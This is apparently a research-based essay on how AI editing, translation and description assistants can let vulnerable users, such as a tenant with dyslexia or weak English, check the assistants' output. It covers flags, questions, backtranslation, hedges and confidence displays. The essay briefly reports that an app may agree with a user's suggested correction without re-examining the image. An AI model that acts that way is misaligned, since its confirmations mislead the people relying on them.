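Suppose the tenant's draft reads "I am now able to pay", but the rest of the letter asks for more time. The assistant suspects that "now" should be "not", with a 30% chance of being mistaken, and the wrong word would mean a loss of 100 for her either way. The expected loss is 70 if the assistant leaves the text alone and 30 if it changes the word silently. If it flags the word, the expected loss is 7 for the careful reader and 25 for the tenant. If it asks a question, with e = 0.05 and k = 3, the expected loss is 8. The careful reader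 does about equally well with a flag or a question, but the tenant does far better with a question.

Asking the user depends on her answering questions more reliably than she checks text, so the wording of the question matters. If the assistant asks "Did you mean 'now' or 'not'?", she has to compare two short words that differ by one letter. She can answer "Can you pay the rent now?" from what she already knows.

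Asking about minor corrections is a bad idea even when the questions are easy to answer. In the earlier example, the assistant had a 2% chance of being wrong, so following an answer that is wrong 5% of the time would add errors. *CAPTURE* notes that an agent can do better by combining the answer with its other evidence.

An assistant can ask a question without stopping the rest of its work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's limited attention and can continue with other tasks while they wait. An assistant could correct the rest of the letter and put its one question at the end. Questions help much less in reading tasks. The tenant can say what she wants to know about her landlord's letter, but she cannot tell the assistant what an unclear sentence in it means.

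### Rare errors and false flags

Most changes are sound, so even a fairly accurate checker will raise mostly false flags. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 18 wrong changes and 98 sound ones, so about 84% of its flags are false. If the assistant improves and makes only 10 wrong changes, about 92% of the flags are false, even though the checker is no worse.

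*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for patients about to receive treatment. Nausea got worse after 9.2% of treatments, and the system's nausea alarms were right 28.5% of the time. The estimated risk was therefore about three times as high when the system raised an alarm, but most of these alarms were still false.

A false flag takes up the user's attention, but a missed error can do much more harm, so flagging can still be worthwhile when a high share of flags are false. This table applies the earlier costs to the 1,000 changes, 20 of which are wrong.

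| Policy | Total cost, q = 0.8 | Total cost, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Make every change silently | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Leave everything alone | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Flag every change | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| Flag suspect changes, make the rest silently | 676 | 1,756 |
| Leave suspect changes unmade, make the rest silently | **374** | **374** |

The best policy for both users has no flags. When a correction is optional and the checker finds it suspect, the assistant can keep the user's own wording, and the result doesn't depend on how well she reads. This works because the original errors do little harm. If a sentence is so garbled that leaving it would mean a loss of 20, flagging a suspect change means a loss of about 4 for the careful reader and about 13 for the tenant, while the question described above would mean a loss of 8 for either of them. Flags are then best for the careful reader and questions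 for the tenant.

### Alert fatigue

So far q has not depended on how many flags the user sees. In practice, people who receive many warnings may start to ignore them, a problem called *alert fatigue*. The best data come from hospitals and clinics, where software warns staff about drug interactions, allergies and doses. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

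Overriding an alert is often correct. In the studies that judged the overrides, reviewers found between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, for instance because the patient had already tolerated the drug. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also notes that an override may reflect a poor alert rather than an inattentive nurse. High override rates therefore show that most alerts don't change what clinicians do, but they don't show how many useful warnings clinicians miss.

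In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied what causes alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than familiarity. The study was observational, and clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways.

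If users responded to flags in a letter as these clinicians did to reminders, a reader whose q is 0.8 for a single flag would have a q of 0.56 with two flags and 0.39 with three. With three flags, q would be below 0.5, the level above which flagging is better than a silent change. Nobody has measured this for letters, and a tenant who writes one letter a month sees far fewer notices than a clinician who receives thousands of reminders a year. But reading is harder for her, so she may well tire of notices sooner.

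One response is to limit the number of flags. In the cancer study, raising alarms for each symptom on 10% of treatments meant that 35.7% of treatments had at least one alarm. To bring that total down to 10%, the researchers first tried giving every symptom an equal share of the alarms, then tried using a single risk threshold for all symptoms. Under the single threshold, the system raised no alarms for nausea or anxiety.

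An assistant that ranked changes only by the chance of error could end up never flagging a changed date, because it rarely gets dates wrong. *Calibrated flagging* avoids this by flagging changes in proportion to both how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Users can then learn something from whether a change is flagged. They learn little if the assistant flags spelling corrections as readily as changed dates.

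### Whether models can detect changed meaning

A policy of not making suspect changes needs a checker that can spot them, and the obvious candidate is a language model, either the same one or another. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this by planting one error in each of 80 English passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four models then judged whether each altered passage kept its original meaning.

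In a second version, Gemma reworded everything around the altered sentence but kept that sentence word for word. In a third, the judges saw the reworded passages again with a checklist covering facts, qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

| Judge | Planted error only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
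|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The same error was much easier to miss in a reworded passage. This is another reason to prefer minimal edits, which are easier for both software and people to check. The results with the checklist also suggest that the judges could often detect the change but did not treat it as important. DeepSeek approved one reworded passage but described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", then rejected the same passage when it had the checklist.

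Gemma's results come closest to testing how a model checks its own work, because Gemma had written the rewording. It approved the largest number of altered passages, but it was also the most lenient before any rewording, so the results do not show that it favoured its own text. The experiment also did not test whether Gemma could find its own mistakes, because Kaliutau had planted the errors. A separate review of 24 of the rewrites found possible further shifts in meaning in 20.

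Checklists may also make models too strict. With the checklist, GLM rejected about 10% of passages whose only change was an added heading, close to the false-alarm rate assumed above. Kaliutau did not test how often the judges would reject a good paraphrase, so the rate for ordinary edits could be higher. The judges were small or fast models, and a company's best model might do better.

Inconsistency between attempts may also be a warning sign, and the voting method from Goto and colleagues relies on it. On website text with few errors, the method worked best when all eight attempts had to agree, but even then only 38–42% of the remaining edits matched the human corrections. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a model to judge whether sentences are acceptable or contain clear errors, to separate mandatory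 edits from stylistic ones.

Some assistants may also need help to stop once they have decided to make a change. *DoGBench* (2026) tested AI agents that decide whether a change to a program requires a change to its user guide. Once an agent had predicted that it should edit the guide, it tended to look for somewhere to put new text, even after finding evidence that no edit was necessary.

### Showing and explaining edits

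In 2023, chat assistants typically answered a request for editing with a complete new draft, which left the user to find the differences. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, built an editor called InkSync to avoid this. It used GPT-4 to suggest separate edits inside the document, each of which the writer could accept or dismiss. It also had three safeguards against false information:

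- **Warn:** a notice appeared on any edit that added new information.
- **Verify:** the writer could open suggested web searches to check the edit.
- **Audit:** a separate view highlighted all the text that had come from the system, so that the writer or someone else could check it later.

The warnings relied on checking whether a statement was in the user's draft, which a model can often do even when it cannot determine whether the statement is true. In a sample of 200 edits, GPT-4's labels for new information agreed with a human check 97.5% of the time.

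In the main test of these safeguards, 35 participants, mostly US office workers, customised travel agency emails about destinations they were unlikely to know well. The researchers deliberately had the system make false suggestions. Participants kept 23.4% of the false suggestions out of their emails without the warnings and searches, and 43.5% with both. When another participant also audited the email, the two stages together caught 73%. A check took 44 seconds on average.

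These figures are more encouraging about having a second reader than about warnings, since professionals with a search engine still missed more than half of the false suggestions. About half of all suggestions were false, so a warning was far more likely to be right than it would be in ordinary use. InkSync's warnings also covered only added information and were not designed to catch a deleted "not".

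Showing people the edits doesn't ensure that they examine them. *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of another AI writing tool, reports that highlighted changes helped one participant compare versions. But many participants said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely, despite a confirmation step. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a study that found the same problem among people writing in a second language. Chinese students revising English texts described mechanically clicking "accept, accept".

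Tao and colleagues tested a way to slow people down. Students at an American university wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. Some students had to write a reason for each decision to accept or reject. This group accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who only had to choose. Both groups accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% with written reasons, 81% without), so the requirement did not simply make students reject more suggestions of both kinds.

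Writing reasons raised q in the rule, but it also raised c. For a user with dyslexia, eight written explanations could be harder to read than the original letter. Spoken reasons might take less effort, but the study didn't test them, and many of the written ones were superficial anyway.

The assistant could instead explain its edits to the user. Researchers have studied how to explain grammar corrections in several languages, and *ArabiGEE* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of such explanations for Arabic. Grammatical explanations suit language learners but are less useful for catching changes in meaning, because "corrected the preposition" could accompany the change from "before Friday" to "on Friday" and would make the error look like an improvement. An explanation such as "this now tells your landlord that you can't pay on Friday" would let the tenant compare the edit with what she knows. But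 the assistant can write that only if it has noticed the change in meaning, in which case it could usually just keep "before".

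## Giving the user a check they can carry out

Telling the tenant to read the text carefully is poor advice, because she finds careful reading hard. A more useful check lets her make the comparison in a form she can handle. If her first language is Spanish and her landlord reads English, the assistant can translate the English text back into Spanish so that she compares two Spanish texts. If she reads slowly but follows speech easily, she can listen to the text read aloud. The assistant can also show her a calendar with Friday circled instead of a sentence about dates, or ask "When can you pay?", which she can answer without comparing any texts.

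Researchers have tested this idea mainly on translation, with people who read their own language well.

### Four aids for judging a translation

The most direct test is by Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, who recruited 73 English speakers in the United States with little or no Spanish. The participants imagined passing official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 English sentences, they saw a Spanish translation and decided whether it was safe to share or needed review by someone bilingual. They then decided again with one of four aids:

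- **Error highlights:** colours on the Spanish words that a quality-checking program considered wrong, graded by severity.
- **Explanation:** a few sentences from the language model Llama 3 70B about the quality of the translation.
- **Backtranslation:** Google Translate's English version of the Spanish.
- **Question-and-answer table:** two or three questions about the English sentence, each answered once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

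Five bilingual judges had classified half the translations as safe and half as needing review. Nine of the ten bad translations contained a serious planted error, such as an altered or missing detail. The researchers excluded one participant who failed the attention checks, leaving 18 people per aid.

| Aid | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Confidence-weighted accuracy before | Confidence-weighted accuracy after |
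|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | **76.5%** | 0.282 | **0.488** |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 0.188 | 0.388 |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 0.232 | 0.353 |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 0.156 | 0.239 |

*Confidence-weighted accuracy* combines whether people are right with how sure they are. Each decision scores c/5 if it is right and −c/5 if it is wrong, where c is the person's confidence from 1 to 5, and the scores are then averaged. Suppose two people each judge four translations and get three right. The first reports a confidence of 5 on her right answers and 1 on her wrong one, so she scores (1 + 1 + 1 − 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.7. The second reports 2 on his right answers and 5 on his wrong one, so he scores (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.05. They are equally accurate, but his confidence would mislead him because it was highest when he was wrong.

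People can also raise their score on this measure just by reporting higher confidence. Someone who is right three times in four scores 0.3 if she always reports a confidence of 3, and 0.5 if she always reports 5. So a higher score doesn't prove that a person has become better at knowing when she is wrong.

People who used the tables did best on both measures, but they had also started ahead. Accuracy rose slightly more with backtranslation, and the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors also appear to assume that the 360 decisions in each group were independent, although only 18 people made them, so even the significant differences are less certain than they look. The safest conclusion is that the two aids that let people compare English with English helped more than the two that rated the Spanish for them.

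### Highlights and explanations

Highlights failed because they marked words in a language the participants could not read. One participant complained that the tool "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". People who had highlights reported the most mental effort and rated their aid the least helpful. Highlights in a letter could cause the same trouble for a user with dyslexia, because they show her where to look but she still has to read the text.

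Explanations were in English, and participants rated them as helpful as backtranslation and the tables (4.39 out of 5 for all three). One wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." All three aids led participants to change a wrong decision to a right one in about 19% of cases. But explanations helped less overall because they led participants to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the tables and 7.2% for backtranslation.

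Ki and colleagues call this over-reliance on the aid. By their count, 31 of the 48 mistakes were false alarms, in which the person had rightly judged a translation safe and then decided to hold it back. Half of the safe translations contained a small flaw, such as a misspelling or odd word order, and an explanation that mentioned the flaw may have made it sound serious. People caught about 68% of the bad translations with explanations and 69% with the tables.

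An explanation can also have the opposite effect. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. Participants had the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

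| Help provided | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The accuracy figures are similar, but the rates at which people accepted wrong answers differ widely. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when shown an explanation, 26% when shown the full article and 19% when shown the paragraphs. People shown explanations did not report trusting them more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they did report more trust in the system that produced the answers.

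The second experiment is a harsh test because its model was instructed to justify every answer, and people became less suspicious of bad answers. Ki's model instead had to assess a translation, and people became more suspicious of good translations. Together, the results suggest that people who have no other way to check the output tend to adopt the judgment that the explanation supports.

### Bad translations are harder to spot

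Without help, Ki's participants correctly judged 73% of the good translations and 51% of the bad ones, which is about chance for the bad ones. The tables raised these figures to 85% and 69%, and backtranslation raised them to 81% and 62%. With the best of the four aids, participants would still have shared nearly a third of the bad translations.

This may be partly because a bad translation usually differs from a good one in a single detail. With a matching table or backtranslation, the user can confirm a good translation at a glance. To reject a bad one, the user has to notice the detail and decide that it matters. The tables make the detail easier to notice, because the answers are short and the colour shows where they differ, but only if one of the questions covers it. If no question covers the dose of a medicine, every answer in the table can match even though the dose is wrong.

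Questions can also test whether a text serves its purpose. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses comprehension questions to test whether a translation preserves enough key information for its reader, which is a more practical standard than general quality. For a letter about rent, the key information is probably the amount, the date and what the tenant is asking for.

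### Backtranslation in hospitals and on web forms

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) found that backtranslation helped physicians less on average than labels from a quality-checking program, but helped them more with dangerous errors. In the experiment, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese looked at 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a backtranslation or a label. The program labeled each translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some.

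The labels raised confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale where 100 is perfect. Backtranslation left it almost unchanged, at 7.9 before and 8.6 after. But the results were very different for individual sentences that bilingual physicians had rated as risky in translation:

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Right decisions with backtranslation | Right decisions with labels |
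|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels were often wrong about the sentences that mattered most. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, the program gave two its lowest label and called another two consistent with the source. A doctor who sees only a label can't tell that it is wrong, but she can use her own knowledge if she sees an English sentence with the wrong medicine in it.

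Confidence-weighted accuracy favoured the labels because it counts a mistake about a harmless sentence as much as one about a life-threatening sentence. Physicians with labels did better on adequate translations but worse on inadequate ones than physicians with backtranslation. Backtranslation may simply have made people warier, since it often looks clumsy even when the translation is fine. Rejecting some good translations would be reasonable in a hospital, where Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. For a tenant's routine letter, rejecting many good translations could be worse than having no aid.

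Ki's experiment probably overstates how well backtranslation, and the question-and-answer tables built on it, work. It used errors planted in otherwise sound reference translations, and a clean error of that kind tends to show clearly in the English backtranslation. The doctors, by contrast, saw Google Translate's own errors after Google Translate had processed them a second time.

An older experiment on writing messages is more discouraging. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, which they did not know. Participants typed a query in English, saw the translation, and could reword the English until they were satisfied. Depending on the trial, they also saw a backtranslation, highlights on doubtful English words, suggested paraphrases, some combination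 of these, or none of them.

Backtranslation raised people's confidence in the result by about 0.6 on a five-point scale, but it did not significantly improve the translations, according to native speakers of Czech and Estonian. Rewording sometimes helped. When the Czech for "I teach my son English" referred to an Englishman, one participant fixed it by changing "English" to "English language". But another participant changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", and the Czech then suggested that the card was obsolete.

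Most people's extra confidence may have been justified, since the translations averaged about 4.2 out of 5 for quality, which also left little room for improvement. More worryingly, confidence barely correlated with quality (0.14). Zouhar and colleagues also measured the quality of the final messages, while Ki's participants had to spot bad translations. An aid could help someone decide to ask a bilingual neighbour without helping her repair the sentence herself.

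### How a backtranslation can mislead

A backtranslation involves two translations, and either can go wrong. Sometimes the second one cancels out the first one's error. Suppose a Spanish-speaking tenant writes to her landlord:

- **She writes:** *Su hermano tiene la llave*, meaning "Your brother has the key".
- **The English says:** "His brother has the key".
- **The backtranslation says:** *Su hermano tiene la llave*.

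The Spanish word *su* can mean "your", "his", "her" or "their". The backtranslation matches her sentence exactly, but the landlord will wonder whose brother has the key. A question-and-answer table would miss the error too, because the answer to "Who has the key?" is *su hermano* both times.

Backtranslation can also make a correct translation look wrong. If she writes *Soy la inquilina*, the translation "I am the tenant" is correct. But the English does not show whether the tenant is a woman, so the backtranslation may be *Soy el inquilino*, which describes a man. She may then spend time trying to fix a correct sentence.

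In the first case, an assistant that noticed the ambiguity could resolve it by asking her, in her own language, whether she means the landlord's brother or someone else's.

Backtranslation also helps only when the user is the one writing. If the tenant receives a Spanish translation of her landlord's English letter, translating it back gives her English text she can't read. Ki and colleagues make the same point about people who read only the target language, but they did not test any such readers.

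### Labelling and editing

People with some command of the other language can do more than accept or reject a translation. The question is how much of the work to give them. Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, paired 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States with 45 native English speakers for a half-hour text chat about choosing a home. The immigrants had a medium level of English. They wrote in Mandarin, saw an English translation, and had one of three interfaces:

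- **Labelling:** they could mark the translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which their partner also saw.
- **Editing:** they could change the English before sending it.
- **Editing with hints:** they could also see two paraphrases by a language model.

| Result | Labelling | Editing | Editing with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' sense of control, out of 7 | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| Topics raised per pair | 6.20 | 7.93 | 9.00 |
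| Immigrants' follow-up messages per topic | 3.76 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Agreement on priorities, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The last row compares the two partners' rankings of five considerations, such as cost and schools, by importance to the family in the exercise. People who could edit felt more in control and raised more topics, but they discussed each topic less and understood each other less well by the end. The hints did not significantly increase participants' sense of control.

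Xiao and colleagues suggest that when people edited in a language they knew poorly, it took their attention away from the conversation. This is plausible, since recognising a bad sentence is easier than writing a good one. But participants reported the same workload with all three interfaces, so the extra effort is an inference. Another possibility is that people who could only label a bad translation explained themselves again in the next message, which would add follow-up messages and might also improve understanding.

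The study did not measure whether edits made the English more accurate, and a tenant who sends a letter cannot explain herself in a second message. Still, the study gives a reason to let users mark a doubtful sentence without having to fix it. The assistant could then offer another version or ask what they meant. The researchers similarly suggest prompting people to edit when a serious misunderstanding is likely.

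### Checks for people who read with difficulty

The same principle applies when both texts are in English and the user has difficulty reading. Three checks seem promising: hearing the changes read aloud, hearing a summary of them, and answering short questions about meaning. None of the experiments above tested these checks with people who have dyslexia or low literacy. LaMPost, the email editor for adults with dyslexia, could read its suggestions aloud, but its researchers did not count how many errors this helped people catch. The details that follow are therefore proposals.

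**Read-aloud comparison.** The assistant plays the tenant's sentence and then the edited one. Playing a 200-word letter and its draft in full takes nearly three minutes at 150 words a minute, and she would have to remember one while listening to the other. Playing both versions of just three changed 12-word sentences takes about half a minute. Playing the edited version first may be better, because knowing the intended meaning can make an error harder to notice, as the Spanish earthquake instructions suggested. A tenant who has just heard "before Friday" might hear it again when the voice says "on Friday".

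Having a letter read aloud has limits as a check. "Can pay" and "can't pay" sound similar when spoken quickly, so the voice should say "cannot". A listener also won't notice "knot" written for "not", although the landlord will see it. Some people won't want to hear a letter about their debts read out on a bus.

The assistant could summarize its changes aloud, for example, "Your letter said you can't pay before Friday. It now says you can't pay on Friday." The closest parallel is *GenAssist* (2023), a system for blind people who create images with AI. It describes how several generated images resemble and differ from one another, checks each against the request, and points out details that nobody asked for. A summary of edits could likewise describe how the new version compares with the old, check it against the request, and point out claims that the assistant added.

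The tenant might have to rely on the summary just as she relied on the edit. To reduce this risk, ordinary software should list the changed words, and the language model should only put that list into plain speech. The summary should also leave out praise such as "I made this clearer", because people readily follow explanations.

The software can ask about the letter's meaning in questions the user can answer without reading it. For example, "Can you pay on Friday?" is better than "Is the date in the letter right?", which she would have to read the letter to answer. If she says yes and the letter says no, the software can report the conflict. This works like Ki's table, except that one column comes from her own knowledge, so it could even catch a mistake in her draft.

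Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer, but if "yes" always means that the letter is fine, a tired user can approve a bad letter by agreeing with everything. Some questions should therefore have "no" as the expected answer, or ask for a fact, such as "What is the first day you can pay?" Questions based on her draft can reveal what the edit left out, and questions based on the edited letter can reveal what the edit added. Ki's tables used only the source.

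A picture could replace some of these questions. A calendar drawn from the edited letter, showing when she can pay, would let her spot the wrong day without reading a sentence. But the picture has to show the detail in doubt, and many parts of a letter, such as its tone or a legal condition, are hard to draw. In the museum study by Xiao and colleagues, photographs were the options people chose between, not a check on the translation.

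All three checks are for writing tasks. When the assistant summarizes her landlord's letter, it can attach the original sentence to each point and read both aloud so she can compare them, much as people used the three paragraphs to check the answers about animals. This may help if she can follow the original when she hears it, but it won't help if the original is in a language she doesn't know or the summary leaves something out.

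### Asking a second system

Blind people who use AI to describe images face a similar problem. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that they still cannot independently confirm what an AI system tells them. Many have learned to compare systems instead. The participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) switched between apps and devices, including older portable scanners, but this did not always work. One person could not check a set of buttons with a text-reading app because the buttons were marked with symbols.

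*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that compares image descriptions for the user. It collects three descriptions of an image from each of three models (by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), then reports where they agree, where they disagree, and what only one of them mentions. Fifteen blind or low-vision people tried it on images chosen to be difficult.

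| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per image | Rated reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Nine separate descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined description and summary of differences | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Participants reported 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined version as with a single description. But nine descriptions also contain more wrong claims than one, so the share of errors caught did not increase 4.9-fold. Some reports were false alarms, including 13 of the 118 made with the combined version. The stronger evidence is that, with several descriptions, participants based about 95% of their reports on an inconsistency. With one description, they mostly had to rely on a lack of detail, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is true.

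A tool like this could help with the landlord's letter. Two systems could each summarise it, and a third could tell the tenant, aloud in her first language, that only one summary mentions a late fee, so she would know to ask about it. Chen and colleagues found that 11 of 15 participants liked the summary of differences best, which is encouraging for people who would struggle to read nine versions.

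The main weakness of comparing two systems is that both can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more. In one set of test questions, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 5 letters out of 100, and a second system makes the same error in 3 of those 5. Comparing them would expose two errors, but the systems would agree on the other three. Agreement therefore gives the tenant some reason to trust a letter more, but a much weaker reason than if the systems' errors were independent.

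Asking the same system again is weaker still. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 11 blind people who used the app Be My AI for ten days. When it gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked whether the label said $69.99. The app corrected itself, but the researchers point out that a system may agree with such a correction without looking at the image again. Asking "What price is on the label?" in a new conversation would have been a better test because that question doesn't suggest an answer. The check also depended on his suspecting the price. Other participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

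Some participants in *Misfitting With AI* occasionally asked a sighted person to confirm a result, partly to learn when they could rely on the tool. The tenant could do the same with a neighbour who reads well. Most letters will be fine, so she would learn little about rare errors from a few random checks. She would do better to ask the neighbour to check letters about money or her tenancy.

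## Confidence statements, warnings and calibrated trust

If an assistant stated how sure it was of each letter, the tenant could use that to decide which ones to take to her neighbour. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate and she acts on it sensibly, which accuracy alone does not guarantee.

### Calibrated models and calibrated trust

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the letters it labels 95% certain, about 95% should be sound. *Calibrated trust* concerns the user, who should rely on the output about as much as its accuracy warrants. In this invented example, the assistant is perfectly calibrated over 100 letters:

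| Stated confidence | Letters | Sound | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

How much a model's confidence labels help a tenant depends on how she uses them, even when the model's calibration stays the same. If she ignores the labels and posts all 100 letters, 12 wrong ones go out. If the labels scare her into posting nothing, she loses the 88 sound letters. If she posts the 80 letters labelled 95% and takes the other 20 to a neighbour who catches every error, only 4 wrong letters go out.

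A calibrated label can also be useless. Since 88 of the 100 letters are sound, a model that labelled every letter 88% certain would be perfectly calibrated, but she could not use the label to choose between letters. The line "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window has the same weakness, because it appears with every answer.

How much she should rely on a letter also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a wrong letter would be 10 times as bad for her as the trouble of asking the neighbour. She should then ask whenever the stated confidence is below 90%. If a mistake in a reply to an eviction notice would be 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%, and she should take even a letter labelled 95% to the neighbour. Some people already reason this way. In the survey of German-speaking users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 11% described adjusting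 their trust to the situation.

### Doubt in words

Assistants usually express doubt in words, which readers may misinterpret. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance, but each experiment had only 25 American English speakers, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" amounts to four people and may be due to chance.

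*I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether expressions of uncertainty lead to better decisions. The researchers gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, half of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

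| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. When the AI gave a wrong answer with one of these hedges, people got 52% of the questions right, so they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The group without AI, almost all of whom searched the web, did at least as well as any other group.

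The hedges seem to have worked partly because they led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 23.0% of the unhedged answers and 34.1% of the hedged ones. When the doubt is about what the tenant meant, a hedge can help her only if she has another way to check, such as hearing the sentence read aloud.

### Readers who may miss a hedge

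A hedge does not help readers who overlook it. Low (1996), in *Intensifiers and hedges in questionnaire items and the lexical invisibility hypothesis*, examined whether people answering questionnaires usually overlook hedges and so do not respond to them. His participants were students at a British university. Linguists have since asked the same question about people reading in a second language.

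For *Los matizadores*, 30 Spanish researchers read a passage of academic English and tried to pick out the hedges. They often missed them or regarded them as evasive. A few of the American crowdworkers likewise thought the AI hedged to avoid liability. A reader who finds an assistant's hedge evasive may think less of the assistant without looking more closely at the doubtful sentence.

Academic hedges are probably harder to recognise than "I'm not sure", which learners of English meet early. But the Spanish participants were researchers, and a tenant with weak English may know far less of it than they did.

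None of the experiments in this section set out to recruit people with dyslexia or low literacy, so we can only infer how hedges affect them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", compared with 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A reader who skips the word "not" could take the warning as reassurance, unless "maybe" alerts her. Someone who reads with effort may also forget a hedge by the end of a long sentence. A separate short sentence such as "Please check the day", in the user's first language and read aloud if she prefers, would avoid both problems.

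### Confidence by answer, step or word

An answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others, so it might seem helpful to show exactly where the doubt lies. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people in the United States, nearly all of them graduates. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four. They could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no confidence information, and the other three saw the same answers with one of these displays:

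- **Whole answer:** a bar showing a single uncertainty score.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score.
- **Single words:** red shading, darker where the model was less certain of a word.

The word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading did not make people more accurate. The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. The single score had no significant effect on agreement or checking, but both it and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in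 all four groups.

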